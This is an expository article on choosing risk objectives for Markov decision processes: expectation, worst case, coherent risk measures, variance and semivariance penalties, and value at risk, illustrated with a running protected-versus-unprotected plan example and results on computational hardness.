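# Choosing a risk objective for sequential decisions: expectation, variance, percentiles and failure probability

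## Sequential decisions and what a risk objective has to do

Many decisions come in series. A traveller books a flight, then has to rebook when it runs late. A saver moves money between shares and bonds every year until retirement, and a warehouse robot crosses the floor one movement at a time. Chance affects the outcome of each step, so even a fixed plan leads to a distribution of possible total rewards. The theory of sequential decisions under risk deals with how to choose among these distributions. It grew out of decision theory and operations research, and it draws heavily on finance, where banks and their regulators need a single figure for a portfolio's risk.

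To choose a plan by calculation, a planner needs a risk objective, which is a rule that gives each spread of possible outcomes a single number to maximize. The simplest objective is the average. Others subtract a penalty for variability, use a percentile, average only the worst outcomes, or apply a nonlinear utility function to rewards. Planners can also cap the probability of an outcome they have defined in advance as failure. No known objective has all three of the properties a planner would want, which are matching human intuition about risk in every case, bounding the chance of failure, and allowing efficient computation.

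### Markov decision processes and the return

The usual model of sequential decisions under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP), which goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. An agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ and collects a reward $r(s,a,s')$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

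In *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel modelled air travel as a Markov decision process. Each state was an airport and a departure time, and the traveller could either board the flight leaving then or wait. They took the probabilities from United States on-time records for February 2011. A traveller who missed a connection received a new ticket for any route to the same destination. The reward was the negative of the travel time. The model had 124,791 state-action pairs.

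A policy is a rule that fixes the action for each situation, possibly at random. Once the agent has a policy, the return, meaning the total reward over a run of $H$ steps, is a random quantity with a definite distribution:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

If the aim is the highest expected return, the planner can solve the problem backwards from the end, a method that goes by the name of dynamic programming. Let $V_t(s)$ be the best expected reward still to come from state $s$ at step $t$. After the last step nothing remains to collect, so $V_H(s) = 0$. For every earlier step the Bellman recursion gives

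$$V_t(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\,\bigr].$$

A problem with ten states, two actions and ten steps has $2^{100}$ deterministic policies, more than $10^{30}$, but the recursion solves it in about two thousand elementary operations. The work grows as the number of steps $H$ times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For problems with no final step, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give the corresponding equation with a discount factor below 1, which shrinks later rewards and keeps the total finite. Under mild conditions, a stationary policy, which uses the same rule at every step, is then optimal.

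The recursion works because expectation is linear. Reward the agent has already collected adds the same amount to the expected total of every option, so the agent can ignore it. Most risk objectives lack this property. Suppose an agent wants the best possible chance of ending with a total of at least 10, and its last choice is between a sure 4 and a coin toss for 10 or nothing. If it has already collected 6, the sure 4 guarantees reaching the target, while the coin toss reaches it half the time. If it has collected nothing, only the coin toss can reach the target. The best action therefore depends on the reward already collected, even when the state is the same.

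The standard remedy is state augmentation, in which the planner adds the reward collected so far, or some other running quantity, to the state so that the policy can depend on it. In the example, the augmented state pairs the original state with the total so far. Dynamic programming then works again, with a terminal value of 1 if the total has reached 10 and 0 otherwise. Augmentation multiplies the number of states by the number of totals that can occur, but rounding reduces the number of totals. Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib (2026), in *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk*, round each step's reward to a grid with spacing $1/c$, which shifts the total over $H$ steps by at most $H/(2c)$. With ten steps and a grid of hundredths, the error is at most 0.05.

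A modeller can discount rewards by shrinking each later reward by a fixed factor, or by letting the run stop at random with a fixed probability at every step. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that the two methods are equivalent for the expected return but can differ for a risk-aware agent. Random stopping adds spread to the total reward, which does not affect the average but can matter to an agent that accounts for risk.

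### The average and the worst case

The law of large numbers makes the average a natural target for anyone who plays the same game many times. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble has the higher mean, 5.5. Over a thousand independent plays, the probability that it earns less in total than the reliable policy is only about 1 in 500. In a single play, however, it earns nothing half the time, so preferring the reliable 5 is reasonable.

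Moldovan and Abbeel list several ways in which repetition can fail. Some games, such as investing for retirement, take too long to play twice. In others, such as skydiving or crossing the road, a player who loses cannot try again. And for some, such as the stock market, independent copies of the game do not exist.

The essay *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* stresses that maximising an expectation need not make a good long-run result likely, even when the decision is repeated many times. Suppose a bettor stakes everything each round on a fair coin that triples the stake on heads and takes it on tails. Each round raises expected wealth by half. After ten rounds the mean is nearly 58 times the starting sum, but the probability of having any money left is 1 in 1,024. The law of large numbers does not apply to the bettor's wealth, because one loss ends the series and so the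 results do not add up independently of one another.

A more fundamental reply in favour of averaging is that it may be the right rule applied to the wrong quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes expected utility theory, in which an agent weights the utility of each outcome, rather than its monetary value, by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each further ducat is worth less to a person who already has many. An even chance of 20,000 ducats may therefore be worth 9,000 to a rich man but not to a pauper. The encyclopedia discusses two kinds of support for maximising expected utility. One relies on long-run results, while the other uses representation theorems to derive the rule from conditions on consistent preference and needs no repetition. So if the rewards in an MDP were utilities and added up over time, a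 planner could maximise their average even in a decision taken once. In practice the rewards are usually hours, money or points, and someone still has to choose the function that converts a total into a utility.

Skalse and Abate show that a designer cannot, in general, build that curve into the reward for each step and leave the Bellman recursion unchanged. They require a reward function to rank all policies in the intended order, because real planners rarely find the optimum and need a sound ranking of the imperfect policies they do find. Under that requirement, a reward defined on the original states and actions can reproduce only straight-line transformations of the total return, not curved ones. Some reward function always meets the weaker requirement of making a given deterministic, stationary policy optimal, but a designer who could write down that reward would already know the policy.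 Augmenting the state with the running total avoids the problem, because the designer can then give the whole transformed amount as a reward at the final step.

The opposite extreme from maximising the average return is to maximise the worst-case return. This can be computed by replacing the weighted sum over possible next states in the Bellman recursion with a minimum. But probabilities have no effect on this objective, so a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance counts as much as a likely one. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, remark that an autonomous car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. They also object to the average, because they doubt that a passenger would be glad to hear that the car does not crash on average.

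Too much caution can also make an agent act aimlessly. Moldovan and Abbeel built a small grid world in which an intended move succeeds with probability 0.93 and each of the seven other directions occurs with probability 0.01. The reward is 35 for entering a goal square, −35 for entering a trap, and −1 for every other move. Any move might slip, and slips might continue until the agent falls into a trap, so every action has the same worst case and the worst-case policy moves at random. The worst case is still a useful objective where the possible disturbances are small and bounded. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of low-level control tasks, such as keeping a robot on a planned trajectory.

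### The problem as Moldovan and Abbeel put it

Most people's idea of sensible caution lies between these two extremes. Moldovan and Abbeel opened their paper with the example of a traveller flying from Shreveport, Louisiana, to Aguadilla, Puerto Rico, for a meeting where arriving late would be disastrous. The route with the shortest expected travel time, 12 hours 21 minutes, has an 8% chance of taking 22 hours, based on historical data. Another route takes less than 16 hours 19 minutes with 99% probability. The first time is a mean and the second is a bound, so the difference between them is not the average time added by taking the safer route. Still, this traveller has good reason to want the bound. Engineers of large computer systems want the same kind of assurance. Moldovan and Abbeel note that Amazon had its internal services report and optimise their performance at the 99.9th percentile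 so that nearly every customer, not just the typical one, had a good experience.

They saw two obstacles to planning for such wishes. The first is computational. Earlier work had shown that maximising the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and maximising a percentile of the return, are both NP-hard for MDPs in general. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every instance of such a problem in time polynomial in its size. Planners therefore have to use relaxed versions of these objectives.

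The other obstacle, which unlimited computing power would not remove, is that a policy that directly optimises the mean, variance or a percentile can look plainly wrong to the people it is meant to serve. Each of these objectives only approximates their attitude to risk, and a thorough search for the optimum will find the cases where the two differ. Moldovan and Abbeel singled out exponential utility as an exception because planners could optimise it efficiently and its policies agreed with intuition, but it gave no guarantee about the probability of failure. They proposed the Chernoff functional, which adds such a guarantee to exponential utility.

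### Two plans that the extremes misjudge

Mirzanejad and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a two-stage example. An agent first either invests in protection, which leads to a cautious mode of operation, or skips it, which leads to an aggressive one. The total returns are as follows.

| Plan | Usual return | Bad return | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 20 (probability 0.99) | −110 (probability 0.01) | 18.7 | −110 |
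| Unprotected | 40 (probability 0.90) | −100 (probability 0.10) | 26 | −100 |

Backward calculation gives an expected return of 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 110 = 18.7 after investing in protection and 0.90 × 40 − 0.10 × 100 = 26 after skipping it, so an agent that maximises its expected return skips the protection. Someone who runs the plan hundreds of times and can absorb the losses should do the same. Over a hundred runs, the unprotected plan leads to about ten heavy losses, compared with about one for the protected plan, but its total return is still 730 higher on average.

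Most people would still call the unprotected plan riskier, because it is ten times as likely to end in disaster. But the worst-case objective, the most cautious of all, also favours the unprotected plan, whose worst return is −100, compared with −110 for the protected plan. This objective does not take probability into account, so the ten-point difference in the size of the disaster decides the comparison despite the tenfold difference in its likelihood.

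The unprotected plan looks reckless, but it has both the better average and the better worst case. An objective that moves from the average to the worst case as its user asks for more caution can therefore favour protection only at intermediate settings, and has to switch back before it reaches the worst case. Neither plan is better on every measure, since the unprotected plan is far more likely to return more than 20 and the protected plan is far more likely to return more than −100. The choice depends on an attitude to risk, which a risk objective has to express.

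### Properties to look for

Six properties are useful for comparing objectives. Some come from axioms in the finance literature, and others from the needs of planners.

- Monotonicity: an objective never prefers a return that is at least as bad in every outcome. Majumdar and Pavone give a case with four equally likely disturbances. A controller that returns −1, −2, −3 or −4 should not lose to one that returns −2, −2, −3 or −4 under the same disturbances.
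- Attention to how bad the bad outcomes are: returns of −1, −2 and −3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, should beat returns of −1, −1.99 and minus ten billion with the same probabilities. This example too comes from Majumdar and Pavone.
- Credit for diversification: splitting a stake between two independent ventures, each with a 10% chance of failure, cuts the chance of losing everything from 10% to 1%.
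- A dial from risk-neutral to worst-case: a nervous traveller and a relaxed one should be able to use the same objective with different settings of one parameter.
- A readable meaning: "under 16 hours 19 minutes with 99% probability" is a statement that a traveller can check and act on, whereas few people could say what a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.03 commits them to.
- Computability: a planner should be able to find the best policy, or one provably close to it, in a model with a hundred thousand state–action pairs.

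The example of the two ventures also suggests how these properties can conflict. Splitting the stake raises the chance of a loss from 10% to 19%, so an objective that counts only whether a loss occurs will penalise spreading risk, even though it is easy to interpret.

The average meets more of these criteria than its reputation suggests. It is monotone, readable and easy to compute, and it accounts for the size of a loss, though only in proportion. It does not reward diversification, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The worst case is also monotone, readable and computable, but it depends only on the size of the worst outcome. Neither objective has a parameter for adjusting the degree of risk aversion.

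### The coherence axioms

The best-known formal list of requirements comes from finance. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed it in 1999, and *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) traces the whole axiomatic theory to their paper. In the finance setting, a regulator decides how much capital a bank must add to a position to make it acceptable. Majumdar and Pavone apply this to robots by imagining an agency that certifies them and demands a deposit to cover whatever costs a robot may cause, with a larger deposit for a riskier robot.

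Capital and deposits measure risk, so less is better. For an objective $U$ that the planner maximises, which is the required capital with its sign reversed, the four axioms read:

1. Monotonicity: if $X \le Y$ in every outcome, then $U(X) \le U(Y)$.
2. Translation invariance: $U(X + c) = U(X) + c$ for any sure amount $c$.
3. Positive homogeneity: $U(\lambda X) = \lambda\, U(X)$ for any $\lambda \ge 0$.
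4. Superadditivity: $U(X + Y) \ge U(X) + U(Y)$.

An objective that satisfies all four axioms is coherent. With the sign reversed, the fourth axiom is what the finance literature calls subadditivity, which means that the capital for two positions together never exceeds the sum of the capital for each. This formalizes the idea of giving credit for diversification. Translation invariance means that a guaranteed extra cost of 100 raises the robot's deposit by exactly 100, and it gives the objective the same units as the return.

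Coherence rules out some risk objectives but leaves more than one to choose from. Majumdar and Pavone note that the average and the worst case are both coherent, and both rank the unprotected plan first. Majumdar and Pavone add two axioms: returns that rise and fall together should earn no credit for diversification, and two returns with the same distribution should receive the same value. Any rule that uses only the return distribution satisfies the second axiom.

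Positive homogeneity draws the most criticism. Majumdar and Pavone defend it as a change of units, since measuring a journey in minutes instead of hours should not change which route is safer. Föllmer and Weber consider an investor who actually multiplies a position. Under a coherent measure, an acceptable position stays acceptable at a million times the size, which they call questionable from a financial point of view. *Generalizing Markowitz Portfolio Optimization by a Quadratic Risk Measure* (2026) drops the axiom because transaction costs, taxes and thin markets can make risk grow out of proportion to size. Which argument applies depends on whether the agent controls the size of its bets, and the case for homogeneity is weak when it does.

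The common replacement is convexity, which for an objective to be maximised means

$$U(\lambda X + (1-\lambda) Y) \ge \lambda\, U(X) + (1-\lambda)\, U(Y) \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Under a convex risk measure, a blend of two positions is worth at least the same weighted average of their separate values, so diversification can still lower the measured risk, but an acceptable position may become unacceptable as it grows. Föllmer and Weber point out that judging acceptability by expected utility, with a strictly concave utility function, gives a measure that is convex but not coherent. Requiring coherence would therefore exclude a large part of classical decision theory.

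Translation invariance is mostly harmless for rewards that arrive within one short run, but over longer periods it assumes that the present value of a sure future payment is known. *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity* (2007) argues that when interest rates are uncertain, the usual procedure mixes the risk of the position with the risk in the discounting. It proposes a weaker axiom, under which adding a sure future amount raises the value of a position by at most that amount. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) describes a still broader class of measures that keeps only this weaker axiom and monotonicity, which suggests that monotonicity itself is little disputed.

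Credit for diversification is harder to assess outside finance. A portfolio manager can hold half of one asset and half of another, but an agent in an MDP follows a single policy, so the axiom has to apply to parts of the return, which may not be separable. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a humanoid robot that pays one penalty when its torso leans and another when its gaze drifts. The robot cannot perform either task without the other, so the sum of the two separate risks has no clear meaning. Majumdar and Pavone leave open whether such tasks need the axiom at all. Pooling can do harm even among banks, because after a merger a loss in one half can bring down the other, which would have survived as a separate company.

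Föllmer and Weber conclude that no risk measure based on the distribution alone has every desirable property, and that convexity conflicts with robustness. A measure that is robust in the classical statistical sense changes little when the estimated distribution changes slightly, which helps when data are scarce. But a measure sensitive to disasters has to respond to small changes in the probability of an extreme loss. Users who insist on classical robustness and also want to check their risk forecasts against later outcomes by standard statistical methods must give up convexity and return to value at risk, a percentile of the distribution.

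## Penalising variance

The most common way to make the average more cautious is to subtract a penalty for spread. The variance of a return $G$ is its average squared distance from its own mean, which also equals the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = E\bigl[(G - E[G])^2\bigr] = E[G^2] - (E[G])^2.$$

Its square root is the standard deviation. Planners build three objectives from these quantities:

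- Mean minus variance: maximise $E[G] - k\operatorname{Var}(G)$, where a larger $k$ means more caution.
- Mean minus standard deviation: maximise $E[G] - k\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(G)}$.
- Variance cap: maximise $E[G]$ among the policies with $\operatorname{Var}(G) \le v$.

Subtracting $k$ times the variance from the mean mixes units. If the return is in hours, the variance is in squared hours, so a planner who switches to minutes must divide $k$ by 60 to keep the same ranking of routes. Doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a fixed $k$ makes the planner more cautious at higher stakes. The standard deviation has the same units as the return, so its coefficient has no units.

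In the running example, the protected and unprotected plans have variances of about 167 and 1,764, and the unprotected plan's mean is 7.3 higher. Under mean minus $k$ times variance, the protected plan therefore scores higher once $k$ exceeds 7.3/1,597, or about 0.0046. The standard deviations are 12.9 and 42, so under mean minus $k$ times standard deviation the threshold is about 0.25. The protected plan stays ahead at every larger $k$, because a very large $k$ favours the plan with the least variance, whatever its worst case.

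### From portfolios to Markov decision processes

Penalising variance is an idea from finance. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, objected that an investor who maximises expected return alone puts everything into the security with the highest expected return and never has a reason to prefer a mixture. Markowitz proposed that investors treat expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable. The variance of a portfolio depends on how much its securities move together. Sixty railway shares therefore diversify less well than a portfolio of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, since firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. Markowitz did not fix a coefficient $k$, but left the investor to choose among the efficient combinations, which have the least variance for a given mean or more and the highest mean for a given variance or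 less.

That investor chooses once and waits. An agent in an MDP acts again after seeing part of the outcome, and the variance of its total depends on what it does then. Sobel (1982), in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, derived formulas for the variance of the discounted return and discussed the obstacles to using them to maximise the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, writes the variance from state $s$ under a fixed policy as a recursion much like Bellman's:

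$$\sigma^2(s) = h(s) + \beta^2 \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\,\sigma^2(s').$$

Here $\beta$ is the discount factor and $J$ is the expected discounted return. The term $h(s)$ is the variance of $r(s) + \beta J(s')$ over the possible next states $s'$, which is the spread that the next transition adds.

Computing the variance of a given policy is therefore easy, but choosing the policy is harder because $h$ depends on $J$, which depends on every later action. Xia avoided this problem by considering only stationary policies whose expected return from each state equals a value prescribed in advance. $J$ is the same for all these policies, and policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it state by state, finds one with the least variance. But the planner has to prescribe an attainable mean for every starting state.

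*Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* (Filar, Kallenberg and Lee, 1989) penalises variability in the stream of rewards rather than in the total reward. For example, a stream that alternates between 0 and 10 varies a great deal from step to step, but its total after ten steps is always 50.

### A lucky agent that turns reward down

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a two-step example in which variance is capped at zero, so the total reward must be the same in every run. At the start, the agent can stop with nothing or take a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. After the gamble, it can accept or refuse a sure reward of 1. The best policy is to gamble, accept the sure 1 after a 0, and refuse it after a 1, so the total is always 1.

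Accepting the sure reward every time would give a total of 1 or 2, which is at least as good in every run and better in half of them. This policy has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it exceeds the variance cap. An agent that maximises the mean minus $k$ times the variance also rejects it if $k$ is above 2, as does one that maximises the mean minus $k$ times the standard deviation if $k$ is above 1. None of the three objectives is monotone, because each can reject a policy that never does worse and sometimes does better.

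With a smaller $k$, the same problem appears at a larger prize. At $k = 0.0046$, the value at which protection becomes the better choice in the running example, an agent that maximises the mean minus $k$ times the variance turns down a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 1,000. The ticket adds 10 to the mean and 9,900 to the variance, so the penalty is about 46.

The agent may even seek losses. Suppose it has to take the gamble, and the second step offers a loss of 1 instead of the sure reward. To keep the variance at zero, the agent declines the loss after a 0 and accepts it after a 1, so its total is 0 either way. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that a decision maker who has received unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses to keep the variance small.

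A short calculation shows where further reward starts to count against a policy. Take an outcome with return $g$ and probability $p$, and add a small amount $\varepsilon$ to it. The mean rises by $p\varepsilon$ and the variance by about $2p\varepsilon\,(g - E[G])$. Mean minus variance therefore goes up only if

$$g < E[G] + \frac{1}{2k}.$$

With $k = 0.0046$, this limit lies about 109 above the mean. Neither plan in the running example can return that much, so the penalty does no harm in that example.

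In MDPs where runs can collect very large totals, the effect is unavoidable. *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (Piribauer, Sankur and Baier, 2022) proves that, with non-negative rewards and any positive $k$, a policy that maximises mean minus $k$ times variance must minimise its expected further reward once its total passes a computable threshold. One of the paper's examples amounts to a coin game in which the agent collects 1 for every head until the first tail, and may then take one more unit for free. With $k = 1$, the best cutoff is to take the free unit only if the total so far is below 2. The agent turns it down in a quarter of runs, which lowers the mean from 2 to 1.75 and the variance from 2 to about 1.19.

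### Randomising and remembering

An agent that maximises its expected return can ignore what it has already collected, but under a variance cap that information helps. In the two-step example, an agent that sees only the state cannot tell whether it has won the gamble, so it cannot cancel the spread the gamble creates. It must stop at the start and earn nothing, while an agent that knows its running total earns 1.

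Randomising can also raise the mean reward achievable under a variance cap. Mannor and Tsitsiklis compare an action whose reward has mean 0 and variance 0 with one whose reward has mean 1 and variance 1, under a cap of 0.5. A deterministic agent must take the first and earn nothing, but one that chooses the second with probability 0.29 stays within the cap and earns 0.29 on average. In the running example, a cap of 1,000 excludes the unprotected plan, but a fair coin toss between the two plans has a variance of about 979 and a mean of 22.35, compared with 18.7 for the protected plan alone. Whoever set the cap would probably be dissatisfied, since half the time the agent follows the unprotected plan, which exceeds the cap on its own.

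A deterministic agent can use its memory of an irrelevant event as a substitute for randomising. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe one that takes the risky action only if it earlier passed through a particular one of two otherwise equivalent states. An agent that can randomise, however, needs to know only the state, the time and the running total of reward.

Under mean minus variance, randomising brings no gain. If an agent follows policy A with probability $p$ and policy B otherwise, Piribauer and colleagues show that the variance of the mixture is

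$$p\operatorname{Var}_A + (1-p)\operatorname{Var}_B + p(1-p)(\mu_A - \mu_B)^2,$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two means. The last term is never negative, so at least one of the two policies does as well as the mixture.

### Why the problem is hard

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy achieves a given mean without exceeding a given variance, even if policies may randomise and depend on the full history. Their proof turns a version of the subset sum problem into a planning problem. In this version, the task is to decide whether a list of positive integers $r_1, \dots, r_n$ can be split into two groups with equal sums.

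1. Build an MDP that starts with a coin toss. On heads the run ends at once with a total of 0.
2. On tails the agent passes through $n$ states in a fixed order. In state $i$ it chooses between a gain of $r_i$ and a loss of $r_i$.
3. Ask whether any policy has zero variance. Half of all runs end with 0, so the total on tails must be 0 as well.
4. The total on tails is 0 exactly when the gains and losses cancel, which means that the two groups of integers have equal sums.

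With the list 3, 5, 8, the agent can gain 3 and 5 and lose 8, for a total of zero. With 3, 5, 9, no choice of gains and losses totals zero, because the sum of the list is odd. A planner that could always answer the zero-variance question quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly. The puzzle is NP-hard, so the zero-variance question is too.

This proof relies on large integers. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved a stronger result for agents that see only the state and the time, using only rewards of 0, 1 and −1. They used 3SAT, the problem of assigning truth values to variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition can be met in three ways. The process selects a condition at random, and the agent picks a variable to satisfy it. The agent collects 1 if that variable must be true to satisfy the condition and −1 if it must be false. It then moves to a state belonging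 to the variable, where it has to cancel that reward. An agent that knows its running total can do this by picking the opposite sign. An agent that sees only the state and the time can make only one fixed choice per variable, and a set of choices that always works is a solution to the 3SAT problem.

Mean minus variance is no easier to optimise. For runs with no fixed length, Piribauer and colleagues showed that deciding whether its best value reaches a given number is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, whether or not P = NP. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a simpler problem, finding a policy with the least variance among those with the highest expected return.

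### What planners can compute

The subset sum proof does not rule out pseudopolynomial algorithms, whose running time grows with the size of the numbers in the problem, not just with their number of digits. If every reward is an integer between $-K$ and $K$, the total over $T$ steps can take at most $2KT + 1$ values. A model with 1,000 states, 50 steps and integer rewards between $-10$ and $10$ therefore has at most about a million combinations of state and running total.

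Mannor and Tsitsiklis set up a linear program over the frequencies with which the agent visits these combinations. The mean of the total and the mean of its square are both linear in the frequencies, although the variance is not. A planner can therefore use the program to check whether a policy exists with a given exact mean and at most a given variance. Solving it for a grid of means approximates the trade-off between mean and variance to within a chosen error in each, and rounding extends the method to rewards that are not integers. They left open whether a pseudopolynomial algorithm could compute the trade-off exactly, or even find the least possible variance when the mean does not matter.

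For mean minus variance over a fixed number of steps, Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, use the fact that the average squared distance from a number $y$ is smallest when $y$ is the mean. This lets them rewrite the problem as

$$\max_{y}\,\max_{\pi}\; E_\pi\bigl[\,G - k\,(G - y)^2\,\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over policies. For a fixed $y$, this is the expected value of a function of the total, which dynamic programming can maximise once the state includes the running total. The algorithm starts from any policy, sets $y$ to that policy's mean, solves for the best policy given $y$, and repeats until nothing changes. Each change of policy improves the objective, and the process ends after finitely many rounds.

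In general, the algorithm ends at a local optimum, because the best attainable value as a function of $y$ consists of pieces of parabolas and can have several peaks. Xia and Yu prove that it finds the global optimum if states and actions are real numbers from convex sets and both rewards and transitions are linear in them. Investing over several periods meets these conditions, and the method reproduces Li and Ng's 2000 formula for that problem.

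An inventory problem with whole units of stock does not meet these conditions. With an opening stock of 4 units or fewer, the algorithm found the global optimum from every starting value of $y$ that Xia and Yu tried. With more stock, some starting values led to local optima slightly worse than the global one. They could check this by searching a fine grid, which is feasible for a problem of this size because $y$ is a single number.

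The inventory results also show how severe a penalty of $k = 2$ is. Starting with 10 units of stock instead of 0 raises the optimal policy's mean return from 54.4 to 74.0, but it also almost doubles the variance, so the objective falls from −80.3 to −189.3.

### Where variance is a sound measure

Variance is a good guide when returns are close to normally distributed, because the mean and variance determine a normal distribution. Totals of many small, roughly independent rewards tend to be close to normal. For a normal distribution, any percentile is the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation (about 2.33 for the worst 1%), and the Chernoff functional has the same form with a different multiple. Piribauer and colleagues note that, for normal returns, maximising the expected value of the exponential utility $-e^{-ax}$ is equivalent to maximising the mean minus $k$ times the variance,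 with $k = a/2$. In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976), Markowitz defended the approach more broadly, for cases where a function of mean and variance closely approximates the investor's expected utility.

The plans' returns in the running example are far from normally distributed. The unprotected plan returns −100 or less about once in ten runs, but a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would do so about once in 740. The protected plan's bad return has a probability of 1%, but it lies almost ten standard deviations below the mean, where a normal distribution would practically never produce it.

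Penalising variance also makes sense when too much is as unwelcome as too little. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a process that deposits material on a surface. The manufacturer wants to deposit as much as possible but also wants all components to be alike, so an unusually thick layer is a fault. Piribauer and colleagues mention energy grids, where surplus power is hard to store. In these cases a higher return is not always better, so an agent that holds back after a good start is doing what its user wants, and the failure of monotonicity is no objection.

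### Counting only the downside

Most people who worry about risk worry about low returns, so an obvious repair is to count only deviations below the mean. The semivariance does this:

$$\operatorname{SV}(G) = E\bigl[\min(G - E[G],\,0)^2\bigr].$$

In *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024) found that even when the penalty is on semivariance instead of variance, for every positive $k$ there are MDPs in which the optimal policy has to minimise further reward after a lucky start. Extra reward in good runs raises the mean, which leaves the unchanged bad runs further below it. Suppose that half of all runs return 0 and the other half return $w$. The mean is $w/2$ and the semivariance is $w^2/8$, so the objective $w/2 - kw^2/8$ is highest at $w = 2/k$. With $k = 0.1$, an agent maximising this objective would keep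 $w$ at 20 even if it could raise it to 100 without changing anything else.

The mean absolute deviation, $E\,|G - E[G]|$, avoids squaring and works for mild penalties. Baier and colleagues proved that with $k$ up to 1/2, some optimal policy maximises its expected further reward once its total has reached the highest attainable mean. Above 1/2 this can fail. A prize of $w$ with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing, shows where the limit comes from. The mean is $pw$ and the mean absolute deviation is $2p(1-p)w$, so the objective is

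$$pw\,\bigl[1 - 2k(1-p)\bigr].$$

It rises with $w$ for every $p$ only if $k$ is at most 1/2. Counting only deviations below the mean makes no real difference to this measure, because they always make up exactly half of the total. The agent may also have to randomise, and evaluating this measure is computationally hard even for a single fixed policy, whereas the policy's variance is easy to compute.

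Measuring the shortfall from a fixed threshold $t$ works for any penalty. The objective becomes $E[G] - k\,E[\max(t - G, 0)]$. Because the threshold doesn't move when good runs improve, extra reward never counts against a policy. State augmentation works here too, and with non-negative rewards the planner needs to track the running total only up to $t$. Baier and colleagues solved a model of a computer-network protocol with about 18 million states and a threshold of 13 in about 40 minutes. Their method for the mean absolute deviation took less than 200 seconds on models with up to about 200,000 states.

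All of these penalties can favour the protected plan in the running example:

| Penalty | Protected | Unprotected | Protected plan wins once $k$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 167 | 1,764 | 0.0046 |
| Standard deviation | 12.9 | 42 | 0.25 |
| Semivariance | 166 | 1,588 | 0.0051 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 2.6 | 25.2 | 0.32 |
| Expected shortfall below 0 | 1.1 | 10 | 0.82 |

The shortfall penalty depends heavily on the threshold, which the user has to supply. With a threshold of −100 instead of 0, the unprotected plan has no shortfall and the protected plan has a small one, so the unprotected plan is preferred at every $k$.

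## Optimising a percentile of the return

A penalty on expected shortfall depends on how often the return falls below a threshold and by how much. Percentile criteria keep only the frequency. The best known is value at risk (VaR), the highest threshold that the return falls below with probability at most α:

$$\operatorname{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \max\{\,z : P(G < z) \le \alpha\,\}.$$

An agent whose value at risk at level 0.05 is 20 earns at least 20 in 95% or more of its runs.

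A planner can also fix a target $t$ and maximise the probability $P(G \ge t)$ of reaching it, whereas value at risk fixes the probability and maximises the threshold. Bouakiz and Kebir wrote about this target-level criterion in 1995, and in 1999 Wu and Lin wrote about policies that depend on a target value. Some policy has a value at risk of at least $t$ exactly when some policy misses $t$ with probability at most α. A planner who has computed the best probability for every target therefore also knows the best value at risk for every α.

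The choice between them depends on whether the user knows the target or the level in advance. A borrower who must repay 10,000 on Friday has a target, while a company that has promised to deliver 99% of its parcels on time has a level. *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (Randour, 2016) describes a commuter with two problems. To decide between buying a car and a yearly train pass, the commuter should compare average journey times. On the morning of an important meeting, the commuter wants to avoid being late, even if the route is a little slower on average. Randour treats the second problem as a game against a hostile environment and looks for a route that guarantees arriving on time. If no such route exists, maximising the probability of arriving on time is a natural substitute.

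In the running example, the preferred plan changes twice as α rises:

| Level α | VaR, protected | VaR, unprotected | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | −110 | −100 | Unprotected |
| From 0.01 to just under 0.1 | 20 | −100 | Protected |
| From 0.1 to just under 1 | 20 | 40 | Unprotected |

A user who lowers α from 0.05 to 0.005 to be more careful therefore loses the protection. Under the target-level criterion, the protected plan is better for targets above −100 and up to 20, but only the unprotected plan can reach a target of 30.

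A small change in probability can change the values in the table a lot. If the protected plan's probability of disaster were 1.1% instead of 1%, its value at risk at α = 0.01 would drop from 20 to −110. Percentiles lose the robustness that statisticians value in them where the distribution has a gap at the chosen level.

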